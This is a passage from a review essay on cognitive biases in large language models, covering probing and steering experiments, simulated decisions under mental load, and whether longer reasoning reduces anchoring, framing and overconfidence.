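*CogBias* looked for biases in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to tell prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it. The first probes were over 99% accurate, but that was because only the discouraging prompts began with an instruction to think carefully, and the probes had learned to detect it.

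In the second design, both prompts contained similar guidance. For example, one said that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators" of future performance, and the other said that they do not reliably predict it. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average. This is a fairer comparison, but the two prompts still give opposite advice, so a probe could succeed by detecting which advice the model received, whether or not the model then gave a biased answer.

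A probe trained on one model was right 49.7% of the time on the other, no better than guessing. The directions in the two models' internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of prompt were also almost at right angles. These results are weak evidence that the models represent bias differently, because nothing makes separately trained networks number their internal features in the same order.

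The researchers then steered the models by subtracting the bias direction from their activity as they answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but the learned directions beat random ones by only 1.6%. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Steering may therefore reduce bias mostly by disturbing the model's usual processing. In Qwen, the strongest steering also lowered scores on other tests by an average of 19 points.

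The steering had similar effects in both models, which the researchers take as a sign of shared organisation. But random directions also worked, which offers a simpler explanation. Even finding a precise bias direction in every model wouldn't settle whether models copy the bias from people, because it would show where they store the tendency, not how they acquired it.

### Mental load in people and simulated people

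Of the predictions that follow from copying, the one about unrecorded conditions is the least likely to come true by accident. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* compared how mental load changes biases in 1,648 people and in models that simulated them. Each person talked to a chatbot before making a decision. The chatbot asked half of them easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. For the others, it described a series of musicians in terms of one another (the third plays as many shows as the second, for half the pay of the first) and told them to remember the details of the fourth.

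People who had the harder conversation reported much higher mental demand. They also showed larger framing effects in two of three framing problems. In one of these, a choice between a safe and a risky plan, the effect rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The harder conversation made no clear difference to the third framing problem or to three tests of status quo bias.

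The researchers then gave seven models each person's demographic details and conversation and asked the models to decide in that person's place. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 usually showed a bias where people did, but often exaggerated it. Its framing effects in the safe-or-risky problem were 1.77 after an easy conversation and 2.45 after a hard one. In the other problem where load had increased people's bias, load slightly reduced the model's bias.

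The study correlated the effect of load in people with its effect in each model across the six problems. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.60 with a neutral prompt and 0.77 when the prompt told it to be highly susceptible to biases. For GPT-5 with a neutral prompt, it was −0.77, the opposite of the human pattern. Six problems are too few to trust any of these figures, and none of the 21 correlations (seven models with three prompts each) was statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, the models reproduced the human interaction between load and bias, but the results don't support this.

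Replacing people's replies in the conversation with random text barely changed the accuracy of the predictions, so the models weren't working out how well a particular person had coped with the load. This is roughly what you'd expect if models copy their biases from people, since a model can learn from text which option people usually choose without learning how load changes their choices. The result also doesn't support the idea that models and people share a limited capacity that load uses up. But the models were predicting someone else's decision, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether load affects their own decisions.

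### Does "cognitive bias" assume too much?

Some researchers object to describing these errors in psychological terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, collects several of their objections. Mills and Angell argue that "hallucination" is a misleading name for a model's false statements because it suggests that the model perceives something. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly object to treating the steps a model writes out as a train of thought. The same objection applies to "cognitive bias", which seems to presuppose a mind with faulty judgment.

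This fails as an objection to the definition, because a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, and checking for one requires only answers and a standard to compare them with. Grzankowski and colleagues offer a similar defence. They keep the term for convenience but would accept a definition that mentions only systematic deviations from the best performance.

The objection is stronger when applied to what researchers choose to study. The overview warns that human terms may narrow the approaches that researchers consider, and research on bias gives this some support. Malberg and colleagues took their 30 biases from a list of human ones, so their tests couldn't reveal errors that people don't make. The models' tendency to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, for example, had no counterpart in people. Human terms are harmless as descriptions but can lead researchers to assume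 a human cause.

### Do human-like errors suggest that models think?

Grzankowski and colleagues instead use the likeness to answer a common argument against attributing thought to models. Sceptics argue that a system with a real ability should succeed wherever that ability is sufficient, so a model that solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version never had the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people fail in this way too. When people get the Linda problem wrong, we conclude that something about the problem stops them from using their ability to reason about probabilities, not that they lack the ability.

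Another example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often gave the same answer. Since people make this mistake despite knowing the story, the mistake alone doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

The reply works against anyone who treats one failure as decisive, but it is weaker against a pattern of failures because it could excuse any error as a slip. Researchers can check whether people's errors are slips by changing the problem, and many people who go wrong with percentages succeed with counts. Models sometimes pass the same kind of check. The open models that Jhang tested broke the conjunction rule when they rated statements separately but followed it when they rated them together, so they had some grasp of the rule. Anyone defending the models on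 the altered puzzles would have to name in advance a change that should bring out the hidden ability, and then show that it does.

Sceptics also argue that if a model learned to produce human errors from human text, there is no need to suppose that it thinks. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that learning from text doesn't always rule out thinking. A model that predicts the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also doing a logic exercise, and training on many such sentences might teach it logic. They accept that the sceptics have a better case about consciousness, since the training text is full of people describing their experiences, and a model could repeat those descriptions without having experiences itself.

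The training text contains both human errors and accounts of them, so a model could make these errors whether it reasoned like a person or only reproduced text. The errors can be evidence against the claim that models fail in ways no thinker would, but they add little evidence that models think. Errors that changed with conditions the text rarely records would be more informative, but the load experiment found no reliable sign of these.

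## Does thinking longer remove the biases?

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove the biases. It seems to help most when a model can calculate the answer, and less with open judgments such as how much of a budget to spend. When a model lacks the facts it needs, more reasoning can make it more confident in a wrong answer.

### Fast and slow thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people who are asked the ball's price immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

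The two-process account of human judgment explains such mistakes by separating fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The answer of 10 cents comes from fast thinking, and people can catch the mistake if they make the effort to think it through. Huang and colleagues describe anchoring the same way, saying that the first number automatically shapes a person's estimate and the person must then work to move away from it.

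A model's immediate answer looks like fast thinking, and writing out its reasoning first looks like slow thinking. If the likeness is more than superficial, a model should become less biased as it reasons for longer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave early support for this. Writing out their reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid the traps in puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. But the models also solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer, so they often didn't need to write out their reasoning.

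### Kraishan's test of the prediction

Kraishan tested the prediction on 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, with seven models from four developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer with or without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reasoned, so Kraishan compared them with related models that didn't. The reasoning models could use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens to reason.

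The allowance turned out to be a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. The table shows the average number of tokens each model used:

| Allowance | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests in effect gave GPT-5.1 the same level of effort under all three token allowances. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the smallest allowance in 79% of its replies. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

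The reasoning models were not less biased than the comparison models. The size of their bias, ignoring its direction, was on average 0.031 higher, with a likely range from −0.010 to 0.074. GPT-5.1, for instance, scored 0.30 with reasoning and 0.24 without. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model.

Failing to find a reliable fall in bias doesn't prove there was none, but the result for Claude is fairly precise. A rough calculation from Kraishan's figures suggests that going from no reasoning to 620 tokens reduced its bias score by at most 0.03. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 cover a narrower range of reasoning lengths, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of going from no reasoning to some.

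Only anchoring went in the human direction, with an average score of +0.16 and a positive score in every model. Framing averaged −0.34, the reverse of the human bias. Loss aversion averaged −0.59, but scores on its five items varied so much that the true average could be close to zero. Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also tended to go against the human direction. Availability, the tendency to judge things as more likely when examples come easily to mind, showed no clear effect.

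Where more reasoning changed the signed scores, it pushed them further below zero. If reasoning only corrected human-like errors, the correction should stop at zero. Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have made them overcorrect, but the experiment didn't test this.

One extra instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, did seem to reduce anchoring. Anchoring fell on all five items, but if the instruction had no effect, all five would still move in the same direction one time in 16, so the result falls just short of statistical significance. The average reduction was small, at 0.015, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect.

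The study has other limits besides its five items per bias. GPT-5.1 wrote out very little reasoning, and no model averaged much more than 1,600 tokens at any setting. Most of the models were mid-sized, and stronger ones have since appeared. The results are good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning don't make a model immune to bias, but they can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning in the leading models of late 2026.

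### Studies that found less anchoring

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in haggling. One model played the seller of an item from an online listing and another played the buyer. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. In others, they also warned the buyer about the tactic.

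They scored each deal for the buyer at the agreed price $p$:

$$u = \frac{p_{\text{max}} - p}{p_{\text{max}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{target}}$ is the price the buyer wants and $p_{\text{max}}$ is the most the researchers assumed it should pay. In one negotiation over an apartment, these were $1,530 and $2,244. Two copies of GPT-4o agreed on $2,150 in the ordinary version, for a score of 0.13. When the seller opened high, they agreed on $2,450, for a score of −0.29, so the tactic cost the buyer 0.42. The table shows the average cost over 322 negotiations in each condition:

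| Buyer | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning, built from Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ was less affected by the tactic than Qwen2.5, with or without a warning. But o1 was less affected than GPT-4o only when warned, so reasoning may have helped it use the warning but not detect the tactic without one. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, which fits the results for QwQ better than those for o1. Even for QwQ, the comparison doesn't isolate the length of reasoning, because its further training may have changed other things too. A seller's opening price also differs from a random number because the buyer needs the seller's agreement, and a high opening price may be evidence of what the seller will accept.

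Huang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for reasoning models on estimation questions. Qwen3 showed clear anchoring on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and up to 61% for small models. With 100 questions in the set, the gap between the reasoning models and GPT-4o is only a few questions, and these models differ in much more than reasoning.

Their tests of remedies are more informative because they compared each model with itself. Telling the models to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions from 35% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. Giving them another turn to improve their answers raised the shares to 38% and 48%. The only extra reasoning that helped was having the model first write down a standard for its answer, and it helped only Llama, whose share fell to 25%, while Qwen's was 41%.

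Huang and colleagues also found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where anchoring was mild. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that making models repeat the anchor slightly reduced its effect. Perhaps an anchor appears unprompted in a model's reasoning when it is already influencing the answer, whereas an instruction to list every number makes the anchor one number among several.

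Reasoning doesn't always remove anchoring, even in stronger models. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun (2026) in which strong GPT models remained anchored even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

### Calculation and open judgment

The type of task could explain much of this disagreement. In a base-rate problem, each line of working can bring the model closer to the answer. Jhang found that models came close to the lowest possible error when they broke such a problem into a few arithmetic steps. When they listed several candidate answers with weights, their average error was 2.75 points higher than when they listed candidates without weights. More output helped when it included the needed calculation, but length alone was not enough.

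There is much less to calculate in Kraishan's anchoring scenarios. For example, no formula gives the right share of a budget for a manager to spend on social media. The prompt also leaves out the version of the question without the anchor, so the model can't check whether its answers to the two versions agree. The anchor is already in the context when the model starts reasoning, so it may just produce reasons for a number near the anchor.

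Price negotiation falls between these cases. There is no single correct deal, but the buyer can compare every offer with a target. The benefit of thinking longer depends on whether the model can work out the answer from the information it has. The estimation questions have right answers, but a model that doesn't know how many fjords Norway has can't deduce the number by thinking longer.

Other studies partly support this explanation. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks, because they either made fewer errors or recovered from more of them. On another benchmark, LogiQA2, models without long reasoning did better. The paper concludes that reasoning helps with computation and can hurt when a task mainly rewards recognising a pattern. But LogiQA2 is a logic test, and calling it pattern recognition needs a justification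 besides this result, because otherwise the explanation could fit any outcome.

In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, longer reasoning helped models understand what someone meant in a social situation, even though that isn't a calculation. It hurt on some puzzles about everyday physics and the scope of words, where the model sometimes had the right answer at first and then changed it to a wrong one.

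Harm from overthinking may also be uncommon. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models and found limited evidence that reasoning significantly reduced accuracy on most answer types, although it made the models slower.

### When more thought makes judgment worse

People, too, sometimes judge better with less information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied simple rules that ignore most of the available information. With one rule, called take-the-best, a person deciding which of two cities is larger checks clues in order of reliability, starting with one such as whether either city is a capital, and chooses based on the first clue that distinguishes them. On many problems, such rules do as well as methods that use every clue, or better.

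Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that stopping early is rational when a judge doesn't know how reliable the clues are, because each further clue can add more false certainty than information. By the same argument, longer reasoning should harm language models on questions that nobody can settle.

Bogdan gave seven models 31 such questions, most of them long-range forecasts. A typical one was whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030. The models could answer "cannot be determined", which counted as correct. Another 14 questions had definite answers and served as controls. Bogdan prompted the models to answer directly, to reason in about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or to reason at any length.

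| Reasoning requested | Correctly answered "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| None | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| No limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the control questions changed by less than two points on average, so longer answers weren't generally worse. Most of the fall on the unanswerable questions came from adding any reasoning at all. Going from three steps to unlimited reasoning added only four points to the fall.

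Only the three Qwen2.5 models clearly did worse with reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to do worse, but neither result was conclusive on its own, and the small Phi-3.5 did better. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary from question to question, the probability that the overall effect was harmful fell to 93.5%, just below the preset 95% threshold.

It is also debatable whether the models' answers got worse. A forecaster who thinks the African trade target is unlikely to be met could reasonably answer "no". The experiment shows that reasoning made some models more likely to give a definite answer, which is a mistake only if "cannot be determined" is the best answer.

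*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models that reasoned for longer failed more often, and a moderate amount of reasoning worked best. This correlation alone doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the failures, because a hard question can lead to both long reasoning and a wrong answer. Limiting the models' reasoning reduced the problem, which is better evidence that the length contributed.

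The parallel with people is loose because take-the-best limits how many clues a person uses, while Bogdan's prompts changed how much a model wrote about the same question. Bogdan also didn't test people on these questions, so we can't tell from the results whether deliberation harms people and models under the same conditions.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Longer reasoning can raise a model's accuracy but also make it more confident in its remaining mistakes. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

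On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, accuracy is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. This error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between the low and high levels.

A reasoning trace in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) suggests how longer thinking can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005" and later "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but the date was wrong. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the trace and recur more often. The paper calls this pattern confirmation bias.

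Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call a similar process lock-in. A model starts with a guess that partly shapes everything it writes afterwards, so the text fills up with support for that guess. Suppose a model starts with even odds that the answer is 2005 and treats each repetition of that answer as evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. After three repetitions, the odds are $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ to 1, or about 77%, although the model has learned nothing new.

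The paper's own experiment doesn't support the idea well. On 47 trick questions, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning, although lock-in should eventually raise it. The paper also reports overconfidence above 25 points at every level. These figures can't both be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than overconfidence on the same answers.

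In other studies, reasoning made models more cautious. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several solutions. As the problems got harder, models that reasoned at length became less confident, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after answering. Their confidence after answering was usually slightly better calibrated, with the largest gain in mathematics. This agrees with the LifeEval results, where reasoning models were better calibrated.

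*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a different result on logic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 34 points before it solved the problems to 47 afterwards, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Working through a problem therefore doesn't always improve a model's judgment of how well it has done, even when the problem calls for reasoning.

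In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. The larger the model's reasoning allowance, the more it overstated the experts' confidence, though this doesn't show that it became surer of its own answers. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88%, compared with 45% at its best reasoning allowance, presumably because it could find the reports, which contained information that more thinking couldn't supply.

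People also become surer when they have more time to think, even if their answers don't change, according to earlier research that Mei and colleagues cite. Looking for objections can make people less overconfident, as it did in the experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Mei and colleagues gave a model's working to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.
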